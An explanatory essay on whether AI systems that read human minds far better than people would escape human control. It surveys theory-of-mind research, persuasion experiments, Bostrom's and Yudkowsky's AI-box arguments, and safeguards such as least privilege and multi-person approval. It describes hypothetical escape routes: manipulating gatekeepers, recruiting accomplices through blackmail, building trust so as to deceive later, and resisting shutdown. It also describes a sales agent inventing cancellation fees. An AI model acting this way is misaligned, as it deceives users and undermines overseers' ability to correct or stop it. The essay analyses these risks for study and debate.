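# Whether machines that read human minds much better than people do would stay under human control

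## What it means for a machine to read minds and for people to keep control

Psychologists use "mind reading" to mean inferring what another person believes, wants, feels or intends from outward evidence (words, behaviour, appearance or brain signals). People do it all day. Someone who tells a white lie to spare a friend's feelings, or picks the right moment for bad news, has first judged how the friend will take it. Mishra, an education scholar, gives both examples in *Mind Games* and adds that people use the same skill to make a message more persuasive.

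Machines can now read human minds to some extent. Whether people would still control machines that could do this much better than people do depends partly on what "reading minds" and "control" mean, and writers on the subject use both terms in more than one sense.

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to explain and predict what they do. The usual test is a story about a false belief. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski (2023) used one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag and reads the label but does not look inside. What does Sam think is in it? Anyone who answers "chocolate" has distinguished Sam's belief from the facts, which children usually learn to do at around four or five.

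### Three ways of reading a mind

A customer in a shop that sells phone contracts tells the clerk that a rival charges a fifth less, and that she will leave unless the shop matches the price. The clerk has to judge whether she is bluffing.

The clerk judges whether she is bluffing by how she talks, such as whether she names the rival and whether she hesitates when he asks for details. He is inferring from her words and behaviour, and a computer program that receives the same conversation through a chat window can attempt this too. It requires theory of mind, or something that serves the same function, because a bluff is a statement that the speaker knows is false and hopes the listener will believe.

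Predictions from personal data require no conversation. The shop's records show how long she has been a customer, whether she has opened the cancellation page, and what thousands of customers with similar records did after making the same threat. A statistical program can use those records to estimate the probability that she will leave. Researchers have worked on such predictions for years. AIhub's *Can machines read our minds?* (2020) describes a University of Bristol team's review of 26 studies that used online data to predict personal information. Kosinski, who made his name in this field, said in an interview for a Danish podcast, Techtopia's *Har vi allerede bevidst AI?*, that algorithms can estimate personality, political views and sexuality from a photograph of a face. He conceded that a short personality questionnaire is more accurate. But people can refuse to fill in a questionnaire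 or lie on it, and they can't do either with a photograph that is already online.

Decoding brain signals is the most literal kind of mind reading. A scanner, a cap of sensors or an implant records brain activity, and a program trained on earlier recordings estimates which words, images or intended movements match it. For now, this kind is the least relevant to a shop, because the equipment would have to record customers' brain activity while they bargained. The worry about control is mostly about machines that infer what people think from conversation and personal data, which companies already have in bulk.

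A chatbot built on a language model can both estimate a person's traits from the conversation and word each reply to suit them. Fitting a message to what one knows about its recipient is called personalisation. Kosinski told Techtopia that Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that profiled American voters from Facebook data before the 2016 election, had only a few hundred messages to choose from.

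To illustrate "much better than people" with invented numbers, suppose that 100 customers in the shop make the threat and 50 mean it. A clerk who treats everyone as a bluffer will catch all 50 bluffers but lose the other 50 customers, so a fair score has to count both kinds of error. If the customers' later actions show that the clerk judged 60 of the 100 correctly and the machine judged 90, the machine is much better at reading this kind of bluff, though it may still be poor at telling whether a colleague is grieving.

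Two things complicate every comparison of this sort. First, if the machine had the customer's records and the clerk did not, the result shows that the machine had more information, and the shop could shrink its lead by withholding the records. A lead that remained when both had only the conversation would be harder to take away. Second, accuracy is limited because some customers have not yet made up their minds, and no reader can detect an intention that does not exist.

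Reading the customer correctly also doesn't determine what she does next. The shop has to influence her. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, and it can be honest. A clerk who has read her well might point out that the rival's cheaper contract has no coverage in her village. Manipulation works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them good reasons. A clerk who has read her equally well might sense that she is anxious about missing out and manipulate her by inventing an offer that expires in ten minutes.

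### How a language model can acquire the ability

Developers train a large language model, the basis of today's chatbots, to predict text and then train it further to answer and act as they want. They do not have to build theory of mind into it.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by a large group of researchers, describes how they feed the model billions or trillions of examples. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside its network so that its next guess is slightly better. The text is mostly by people and very often about people. In a detective story, for example, the butler might move a letter from the desk to the safe while the inspector is out of the room. When the inspector comes back and goes to fetch the letter, the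 story should say he goes to the "desk", because he doesn't know the letter has moved. A network that tracks only where the letter is will predict "safe", and training will correct it. Over enough stories, these corrections favour networks that keep track of what each character believes.

Kosinski illustrates the point with the sentence "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", which nobody can interpret without understanding that people have mental states and that these may be mistaken. He told Dolan (2025), in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, that language models are therefore "models of the human mind". This is a hypothesis about what prediction requires, and it does not imply that every model has met the requirement.

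Developers then train the model on people's approval, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and the training procedure rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. A reply that fits the judge's beliefs, or has the tone the judge hoped for, may do better than a blunter one that is equally correct. So the procedure can reward anticipating the judge even though nobody asked for that. One familiar result is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, which Mishra counts among the ways these systems influence people.

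The journalist Robert Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, calls the ability "cognitive empathy" and treats it as one of several that surprised the makers of language models. He also notes that engineers deliberately refined these skills once they had appeared, so "undesigned" describes the ability's origin better than what companies have done with it since.

Researchers dispute whether this ability should be called theory of mind. GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved 75% of Kosinski's false-belief tasks, about the level of a six-year-old. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that researchers should examine simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before crediting models with more. Kosinski, following Alan Turing, answers that the distinction hardly matters in practice. He is right about the customer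 in the shop, who loses the same money either way. But a model that relies on shortcuts may fail in situations unlike anything in its training text, so the dispute matters for predicting how well the ability will extend to new situations.

A chatbot that tells the clerk "she is probably bluffing" leaves the decision to him, but an agent can make the decision itself. An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing code, through software tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as working towards goals with much less human oversight or help. In the shop, an agent with access to customers' accounts could read the complaint, choose a price and send the offer by itself. Suppose the shop wanted satisfied customers but trained the agent to increase renewals, and the agent learned to frighten people with made-up cancellation fees. That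 agent would be misaligned, meaning that it pursues an aim its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned agent need not be malicious or especially good at reading people.

### Three senses of control

People control a machine if they can decide to correct, restrict or stop it and have that decision take effect. Most technical and regulatory writing uses the word this way, though the threshold for losing control varies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that wording, a shop that cannot switch off its sales agent for an afternoon has lost control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a higher threshold, which would exclude the shop's case. The system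 must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this passage as its own definition.

People have a different kind of control, over their own decisions, when they decide in light of their own aims and of reasons they can examine. They lose it to the extent that someone else brings about the decision by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Persuasion alone does not take this control away. A patient who quits smoking because a chatbot honestly explained the risks has made her own decision, even if the chatbot had predicted exactly which risk would persuade her.

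Society's control is the public's ability to restrain whoever holds power, through elections, courts, parliaments and the refusal of officials and soldiers to go along. The public loses that control if a few owners use the machine to govern everyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then no longer need human supporters to seize power. The public could also lose control without a coup. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, warned in an interview with Qureshi that a small elite could gain de facto control of the world's political and economic decisions, possibly gradually. Kosinski told Techtopia about one such route. If people come to send and receive most of what they know through a handful of language models, whoever runs those models can decide which messages get through.

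A president can keep control of a machine while the country loses control of the president. This could happen if he used the machine to read every army officer's messages and identify those who would refuse an unlawful order, then dismissed them. The machine would obey him completely, and he could turn it off at any time. It would be useful to him because he controlled it, so making it more obedient would make matters worse.

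In the phone shop, the customer loses control when the agent frightens her into a contract she does not want. The shop can still correct the agent by the next morning, and parliament can ban the practice. If an agent instead escapes its restrictions through a software flaw, its operators lose control of it even though it has not talked anyone into anything.

Control of the machine is sometimes hard to separate from control of one's own decisions. Suppose the off switch works, but the engineer in charge of it never uses it because the machine has convinced her that all is well with a false account tailored to her worries. In principle she can stop the machine whenever she decides to, but the machine is shaping that decision. Testing the switch or inspecting its wiring would not reveal the problem. Skill at reading people matters to control of the machine mainly because of cases like this.

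### Kosinski's warning

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, expects machines to become better than people at emotional manipulation, partly by learning persuasive techniques from human writing, according to TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that researchers understand their models well enough to avoid large, harmful surprises. Wright replies that if understanding machines keeps people in control, then machines that understand people better than people understand them could gain control over people.

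Kosinski has made this argument the longest, first as a researcher on what data reveal about people and later as a tester of language models. He told the Techtopia podcast that algorithms have a huge advantage over people in understanding and predicting human behaviour. His evidence there is the old and fairly mundane finding that even a simple total of someone's test answers predicts how they will do at school or work better than a human judge does. For language models he relies on a forecast. He expects future models to outperform people decisively at inferring mental states, well beyond false-belief stories, and lists deceit, manipulation and psychological abuse among the possible uses, along with giving good advice and calming conflicts. In the podcast he went further and said that recent models have a human or even superhuman ability to track the minds of characters in a story, which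 is more than his published test of GPT-4 supports.

Kosinski's most widely read statement on control came in the spring of 2023. *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* (Gilson, 2023) recounts that he told ChatGPT to play a person trapped inside a computer and offered to help it escape. It asked him for information that would give it some control over his machine and wrote code for that purpose. In a post that drew more than 18 million views, he announced "a novel threat: AI taking control of people and their computers". But the escape was his idea, and he told Gilson that he did not claim the model was conscious, had goals or really wanted to get out. The model played its assigned part well and, in doing so, gave instructions to the person who had assigned it.

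By January 2025, in his remarks to Dolan, he was asking how people could control entities whose abilities they "might not even begin to comprehend". He did not explain how understanding people better would give such entities power over the people who can switch them off.

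## The argument that a much better mind reader would escape control

Several other writers have each supplied part of the explanation that Kosinski left out. Put together, their argument runs in five steps:

1. Machines come to read people far better than people read each other.
2. A machine that reads someone this well can predict what she will do, including how she will respond to each thing it might tell her.
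3. A machine that can predict her responses can influence her, by choosing the words that lead to the response it is after.
4. The people it can influence include those who hold control of it, such as the engineers who could switch it off and the managers and officials who could order them to.
5. The loss of control lasts, because people cannot undo it afterwards.

Each step depends on the ones before it. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. That is the chance of losing control by this route, but a machine might also escape by other means, such as breaking into computer systems.

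All five steps are about what the machine can do, and a machine with these abilities could use them to help smokers quit. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the machine or its owner has aims that conflict with other people's.

People who disagree about such arguments mostly agree about what machines can do today. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens humanity's survival. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, but people probably disagree about this argument for the same reasons, since it starts with a forecast and then makes three causal claims.

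### From reading to influence

The historian Yuval Noah Harari links reading, prediction and influence in his definition of "hacking" a human being. In *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, a 2018 interview with Thompson, he said it means understanding what happens in someone's body, brain and mind well enough to predict what she will do. He said that whoever can do that can usually also manipulate and control her, and that the algorithms do not have to be perfect, only "better than the average human being".

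Harari was 21 when he realised that he was gay, and he thinks an algorithm that tracked his eyes while he watched television could have told him at 14. As an example, he said that if Coca-Cola had known this and shown him an advertisement with a shirtless man, while Pepsi showed him the usual woman in a bikini, he would have bought Coke the next day and thought that he had chosen it freely.

The mind reading in this example is plausible, but Harari assumes that it would let the machine influence people. He doesn't estimate how many more people would buy Coke after seeing the better-targeted advertisement, and all his worries depend on that number.

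Prediction does not always bring influence. An astronomer can predict an eclipse but cannot prevent it. In the phone shop, predicting that a customer will leave if nobody intervenes is easier than predicting how she would respond to each offer the shop might make. To predict her responses, a program needs records of how similar customers responded to different offers. If the clerks have always given discounts to the angriest customers, those with discounts will have left more often, and a program that doesn't account for how the clerks chose will wrongly treat the discounts as the cause. Even with perfect predictions, there may be no offer that would keep a customer, for example because she is moving abroad.

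Hinton argues more directly that AI could influence people. He thinks language models pick up manipulation from human writing. If so, they can learn what works on people the way they learn grammar, without first working out why it works. In remarks reported by TechRadar, he also referred to studies in which AI was as good as a person at manipulating someone, and better when both could see that person's Facebook page. Since both saw the same page, the AI's advantage could not have come from having more information. But the AI may have written better messages rather than understood the person better, and only an experiment that varies the information the AI is given could show which.

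### What reading a person is worth

The value of reading people is the average success when each person gets the message that is best for them, minus the success of the single best message for everyone. In symbols, if *p*(*t*) is the share of people who belong to type *t*, and *s*(*m*, *t*) is the chance that message *m* works on that type:

value of reading = Σₜ *p*(*t*) · maxₘ *s*(*m*, *t*) − maxₘ Σₜ *p*(*t*) · *s*(*m*, *t*)

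The value can't be negative, because someone who reads everyone perfectly is still free to send them all the same message.

Suppose the phone shop has three equally common types of customer: those who care most about price, those who care most about coverage and those who care most about the hassle of switching. The shop has one appeal for each type. If the appeal that matches a customer's type works 60% of the time and the other two work 30% of the time, sending everyone the same appeal succeeds with 40% of customers (the average of 60, 30 and 30). A reader who always identifies the right type succeeds with 60%, and one who identifies it 70% of the time succeeds with 51% (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30).

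Now suppose that customers differ less, so that the appeal that fits a customer works 42% of the time and the others work 39% of the time. Using one appeal for everyone still succeeds with 40% of customers, but a perfect reader succeeds with only 42%.

| How the shop chooses the appeal | Success when customers differ a lot (60% against 30%) | Success when they differ little (42% against 39%) |
|---|---|---|
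| Same appeal for everyone | 40% | 40% |
| Reader who is right 50% of the time | 45% | 40.5% |
| Reader who is right 70% of the time | 51% | 41.1% |
| Reader who is right 90% of the time | 57% | 41.7% |
| Reader who is always right | 60% | 42% |

If the clerk reads customers correctly 50% of the time and the machine 90% in both columns, the machine's lead in sales is 12 percentage points when customers differ a lot and about one point when they differ little. The gain from reading therefore depends on how much people differ in what persuades them, which experiments on personalisation can measure but a test of the machine's reading accuracy cannot.

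A good all-purpose message reduces the gain further. Suppose the shop finds a fourth appeal that works on half the people of each type. In the left-hand column, a perfect reader then beats the best single message by 10 points instead of 20, and a reader who is right 70% of the time beats it by one point. A reader who is right less than two-thirds of the time would do better to send everyone the fourth appeal.

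A machine could also have great influence over people without reading them individually. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google whom Thompson interviewed alongside Harari, was a magician as a child and learned that some tricks work on everybody, whatever their age, education or language. A machine would have that influence if it found methods of persuasion that also worked on everybody.

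### Messages nobody has tried

Proponents can reply that these calculations assume a fixed list of messages, while a better reader might also write new ones. Suppose the machine understood each type of customer well enough to write an appeal that worked on 90% of that type instead of 60%, and still worked on 30% of other customers. A perfect reader would then succeed with 90% of customers, and the best single message with 50%. Reading would raise the success rate by 40 percentage points, twice as much as before.

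Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI since the early 2000s, argues more generally that people who say they cannot imagine any argument that would change their mind have only failed to find one. He tells them to "respect the unknown unknowns".

He is right that a person's failure to imagine a persuasive message is weak evidence that none exists. An experiment that matches existing arguments to people's known traits would also miss any gain from new arguments. But the reply shows only that better messages might exist. For some people and some decisions, there may be no message that works, just as no offer would keep the customer who is moving abroad. Researchers can at least test whether newer models write more persuasive messages than the best ones people have written.

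A machine could also find effective messages without understanding anybody. The shop's agent could send each of 50 versions of a renewal offer to 1,000 customers, keep the five that bring in the most renewals, write variations on those and repeat the process. After a few rounds, the winning version might threaten customers with a made-up cancellation fee. The agent would have learned to frighten people while storing nothing about them except how many renewed after each version. It would not need a theory of mind to do this, so a theory-of-mind test would not reveal the danger.

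Harris describes YouTube's recommendations in much the same way. He told Thompson that they draw on what has led two billion people to click on another video, and that they account for 70% of what people watch. He compares the viewer to a chess player facing a supercomputer. The comparison exaggerates the conflict, since viewers often want the next video, but it shows how a system can be good at holding people's attention without knowing what they believe.

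Trial and error undermines part of the five-step argument and makes its conclusion easier to reach, because machines could use it to influence people without reading their minds well. But it works best when attempts are easy to repeat and results come quickly. A machine trying to talk one engineer into disabling a safeguard may get only one or two attempts, and a clumsy attempt could lead her to report the machine. Reading her correctly the first time would matter much more than it does in selling phone contracts.

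Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to surpass people at persuasion well before it surpassed them at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Futurism's *Sam Altman Warns That AI Is Learning "Superhuman Persuasion"* (2023) notes that he did not say what those might be. If he is right about the order, people could face a machine that is very good at persuading them while they are still better than it at much else. Precautions introduced only once AI is superintelligent would then come too late to protect people from its persuasion.

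Altman gave no reason for expecting this order, and there is a reason to expect the reverse. In the online discussion *slightly super persuasion will do*, a commenter guessed that superhuman mathematics and programming would come long before superhuman persuasion. A computer can check a proof at once, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts, but it takes much longer to find out whether someone has really changed her mind. The commenter was not sure, because language models already seemed fairly persuasive. The order may also depend on the kind of persuasion, since a machine gets quick results to learn from when it tries to get people to click or renew a subscription, but not when it tries to get an engineer to trust it with more access.

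The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argues that events in 2025 proved Altman right. But strange outcomes are weak evidence of superhuman skill at persuasion, because an ordinary flatterer can do a lot of harm to someone who is lonely or unwell.

### Reaching the people who hold control

So far the machine has influenced customers and viewers, who cannot switch it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the argument to people who can. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that would help a machine take control of the world, along with strategy, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, a machine could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage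 the courses of action it prefers.

According to the guide, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A machine could meet Harari's standard, by reading people better than the average person does, and still be far below Bostrom's. It would still face security teams, rival companies and other machines that might detect what it was doing.

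He thinks that machines could exceed the threshold partly because humans dominate other animals thanks to a fairly small advantage in their brains. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power, so more intelligence does not always bring proportionately more power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether they might be more like an elephant and a mouse.

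Bostrom's best-known case is a machine that its makers have sealed off from the internet and can reach only through a few human gatekeepers. The seal is only as secure as those gatekeepers, and Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* quotes Bostrom's warning that "human beings are not secure systems". Bostrom accepts that restricting the machine to typed text, or even to yes-or-no answers, would make manipulation harder. But a machine that nobody can consult is useless, so its makers have a reason to keep some channel open, and anything it tells them might influence them.

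He also points out that a machine might need only one human accomplice. In a scenario he takes from Yudkowsky, it finds someone online and uses money, blackmail or deception to get them to carry out a few instructions. Fraudsters do this every day, so it would take no superhuman insight. A machine that can choose its target from millions of people needs much less skill than one that has to win over a particular, wary engineer.

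In 2002, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim, which covers even a gatekeeper who is on her guard. He wrote that a mind that thinks faster and better than a human one "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". When people told him that they would keep refusing to let the machine out, he offered to play the machine himself.

Yudkowsky describes two of these games. In each, he and the gatekeeper talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper would win $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if he had not let the "machine" out by the end. Both gatekeepers let it out. Yudkowsky then wrote fuller rules, which he says he had already followed in both games. The player acting as the machine may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking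 but may refuse to let the machine out for any reason or none. Afterwards, neither player reveals anything except the result.

Yudkowsky later played three more games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two, for a total of three wins in five games.

Those wins do show that some players were wrong to be sure that no words could make them open the box. They opened it after about two hours of typing, and the person who persuaded them had only human abilities. Yudkowsky's inference that a much more capable mind would do better is reasonable, though limited.

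The games cannot show how often a real machine would succeed. Even if the five players had been a random sample of gatekeepers, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The players were volunteers who knew that no machine would get out, so they stood to lose a little money and some pride by giving in. The conversations are secret, so nobody else can tell whether Yudkowsky won by reading his opponents well, by making a good argument within the story or by wearing them down. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

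The rules also give one gatekeeper sole power to release the machine. Yudkowsky suggests versions with a committee, including one in which members can report what the machine has told them in private, but leaves them for others to try. The number of gatekeepers could matter more than the machine's skill. If the machine had a 10% chance of persuading any given engineer, and ten engineers could each release it alone, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65%. If three particular engineers all had to agree, the chance would be 0.1%. Both figures assume that the engineers decide independently, which they would not if the first one convinced began to argue the machine's case to the others.

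### Conflicting aims and lasting loss

A machine that could persuade people to let it out of a sealed computer might have no reason to do so. Bostrom bases his argument for expecting a conflict on two theses, which KIT's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, lists separately from the claim about superpowers. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very capable machine need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. An agent that the phone shop has trained to increase renewals can't increase them while it is off, so it has a reason to prevent the shop from switching it off, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

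The two theses do not establish how often the machines that companies actually train will have such aims, or how strongly those machines will pursue them.

The machine's own aims may not matter if its owner's aims conflict with the public's. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) find that some experts hold a "dominance doctrine", that whoever first builds a superintelligence will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Others hold an "extinction doctrine", that people will lose control of it and be unable to regain it. Both groups expect similarly powerful machines at a similar pace, and they disagree mainly about whether the operators can keep control.

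In the owner's version, the machine has to influence the people who could restrain the owner, such as voters, legislators and judges. It doesn't need to manipulate the engineers who could switch it off, because they work for the owner. Harari worries mostly about this version. He told Thompson that it makes no difference whether a company or a government holds the data, since whoever has enough of it "actually rules" and could decide who wins elections. He did not think this was inevitable, and suggested that the public could use the same surveillance to check officials for corruption.

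In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg (2026) describes a scene from a short film in which a family wears smart glasses in a restaurant. The husband, wife and son each see a different virtual waiter, which reads their faces and talks them into spending more. Rosenberg does not regard this as a threat to society, but he warns that the same methods could spread propaganda. The waiter does exactly what its owner wants throughout, although the scene is fiction and selling someone a dessert is much easier than changing her vote.

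Altman has recently named both outcomes as ways that AI could go badly wrong. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports an interview in which he described one person, company or country becoming far too powerful. He also described people ceding control of the future to much more capable systems, "intentionally or accidentally", and being unable to recover it. A company might cede control by handing one decision after another to a machine because it decides better than the staff, until nobody left knows how to do the work. People would then lose control for good without the machine having read or manipulated anyone.

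If a machine persuades someone to free it, people lose control of it permanently only if they cannot reverse the release once they discover it. A con artist's hold often ends when the victim talks to a friend. Likewise, an engineer who has let a machine onto the internet may regret it and call her colleagues, who can disconnect the machine if they still know where it is running. To stop them, the machine would have to keep deceiving everyone who might investigate, or already have copies of itself, money or allies beyond their reach. The machine in Bostrom's scenario gets these partly through hacking and strategy, and hides its aims until it is strong enough to act openly.

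## The arguments that people would stay in control

People who think humans would stay in control object to different parts of this argument. Some doubt that even a machine that reads minds very well could persuade people to do much. Others think it might fool individuals but not the organisations they work for. Others expect a machine that understands people to serve them better. Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker see no reason why an intelligent machine would want power. The argument that people would lose control needs all five steps and a conflict of aims, so one sound objection would defeat it.

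### People resist influence

People learn most of what they know from others, who sometimes lie. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms that keep communication worthwhile despite the risk of error and deceit. In their view, a listener's main problem is the speaker's honesty and interests, more than his competence. The speaker's interests often overlap with the listener's but rarely match them exactly, and he sometimes does best by misleading her.

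People can guard against deception even when they can't spot the lie. A customer in a phone shop may not be able to tell whether an offer really expires in ten minutes, but she knows that the clerk earns money by selling contracts, and she can discount what he says for that reason alone. An engineer could treat a machine the same way. If she knows that it would ask for internet access whether or not access were safe, its request is no evidence about safety, however well it is worded.

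Elections show how resistant people can be to persuasion. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on whether campaign contact changes how Americans vote in general elections, and found an average effect of zero. They then ran nine more experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average was again zero.

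Some people may respond even when the average effect is zero. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman describe how the canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in a campaign to find which voters its canvassers could persuade. Those voters stayed persuadable until election day. In one state, concentrating on them gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. Other campaigns use detailed surveys to find voters who might change their minds over a single issue, such as abortion. According to Mother Jones, this persuades about 1.65% of them, but the group is very small and finding it is expensive.

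These exceptions support the argument that people would lose control, since campaigns did better once they knew more about the people they were talking to. But Working America found its persuadable voters by trial and error, which worked better than the campaigners' own judgement of people. The resulting gain could decide a close election, but it would be of little use to a machine that had to win over one particular engineer.

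Voters in a general election are also unusually hard to persuade, because they know the parties and have usually heard both sides before a canvasser knocks. An engineer who works with a machine every day may have no settled opinion about what it requests, and may have found it right about nearly everything for a year. Sensible people trust a source with a good record, so her vigilance would lead her to believe the machine, and a machine that meant to deceive her could patiently build up such a record on purpose.

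Some people also drop their guard altogether. In the International Cognition and Culture Institute's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer describes a group of believers who did not welcome dissent and made it hard for even a neutral observer to attend their officially public meetings. He asks how people shift from their usual vigilance to what he calls recklessness, and he says psychologists' standard answers include biases, unreliable rules of thumb and inattention. A machine free to choose its target could look for someone in that state.

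In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own self-interest. They think that chance plays a large part in whether such persuasion succeeds, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. They also object that tests of persuasion require too little of participants. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others had to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted, whereas an engineer who frees a dangerous machine risks her career and perhaps much more.

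The reply works best against a machine that asks her to knowingly harm herself. A manipulator would try to change what she thinks her interests are, for example by convincing her that a rival company is about to release something worse and that only this machine can prevent it. She would then believe she was acting in her own interest. Vigilance and self-interest make it unlikely that a machine could talk any given person into anything, but they don't rule out that it could persuade someone, and how much that matters depends on what one person is able to do.

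### Control that no single person holds

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. People would lose control only if a system's capability turned into power, which Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent. For example, a machine might know exactly what an engineer fears but not have the password to any important system.

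Most of the methods they recommend come from existing engineering. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make its actions reversible. They have less faith in requiring a person to approve every action, because the person either ends up approving actions without checking them or slows the product so much that a less safe competitor wins.

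The risk depends on how many people have to agree, as it does with the gatekeepers of a sealed machine. Suppose a company has 100 employees and a machine has a 2% chance of persuading any one of them to connect it to the internet. If each employee can connect it alone, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If two named employees both have to agree, the chance is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The second rule cuts the risk by a factor of about 2,000 without making anyone harder to persuade.

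The two employees need to be named in advance. If any two of the 100 will do, the machine can keep looking until it finds two, and its chance of success is about 60%.

Reporting also helps people stay in control. Suppose that each employee the machine approaches has a 2% chance of giving in and a 20% chance of reporting it, and that a report ends the attempt. Even if the machine needs just one employee to give in, it succeeds only about 9% of the time.

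These figures again assume that employees decide independently. If the machine has a single argument that convinces either everybody or nobody, and a 2% chance that it is the convincing kind, the number of signatures makes no difference:

| Who has to agree | Employees decide independently | One argument convinces all or none |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 100 | 87% | 2% |
| Any two of 100 | 60% | 2% |
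| Two named employees | 0.04% | 2% |

A shared adviser has a similar effect. If both named employees ask the same AI assistant to summarise the request, whatever misleads the first may mislead the second. If the second agrees half the time when the first has agreed, the machine's chance of success rises to 1%, 25 times what it would be if the two decided independently. Companies could guard against this by having the two rely on different sources.

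Critics doubt that institutions will keep such rules once AI does most of the work. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that people moved to mental work when machines replaced their muscle power, and asks what they will do when machines take over mental work too. Requiring two signatures offers little protection if both signatories know only what the machine has told them. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that safety-critical organisations adopt AI slowly, but expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

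Narayanan and Kapoor answer that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI and specifying what it should do. Their best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind.

They concede that this did not happen with social media, where competition pushed companies towards increasingly aggressive recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to act. One reason they give is that everyone can see when a car has crashed, while researchers still dispute what harm a recommendation algorithm has done. Manipulation by a machine would be similarly hard to detect. A customer whom the phone shop's agent has frightened into a contract may never realise it, and then she cannot complain or take her business elsewhere.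 The market pressure they rely on would therefore be weakest against this kind of manipulation.

They also limit their claims by leaving out military AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that they reject scenarios of a very rapid take-off and do not try to imagine a world beyond the one they describe. If machines suddenly became far better than people at reading minds, institutions would have little time to adapt. In a May 2026 follow-up, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue for making society more resilient instead of restricting what companies can release, but acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

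Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore shows that organisations could keep control of a persuasive machine if they made the effort. It depends partly on the view that people resist influence, because the two say that control is easier "if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". It is less reassuring about an owner who sets the rules and uses the machine against the public. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such concentrations of power as a bigger problem than accidents.

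### A machine that understands what people want

Poor mind reading also causes harm. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave an example in an interview with Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast about risks from AI. A robot that watched someone's morning routine and adopted the same goals would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A robot that understood who the routine was for would have coffee ready when the person came downstairs. On this view, the better a machine understands people, the more useful and less dangerous it will be.

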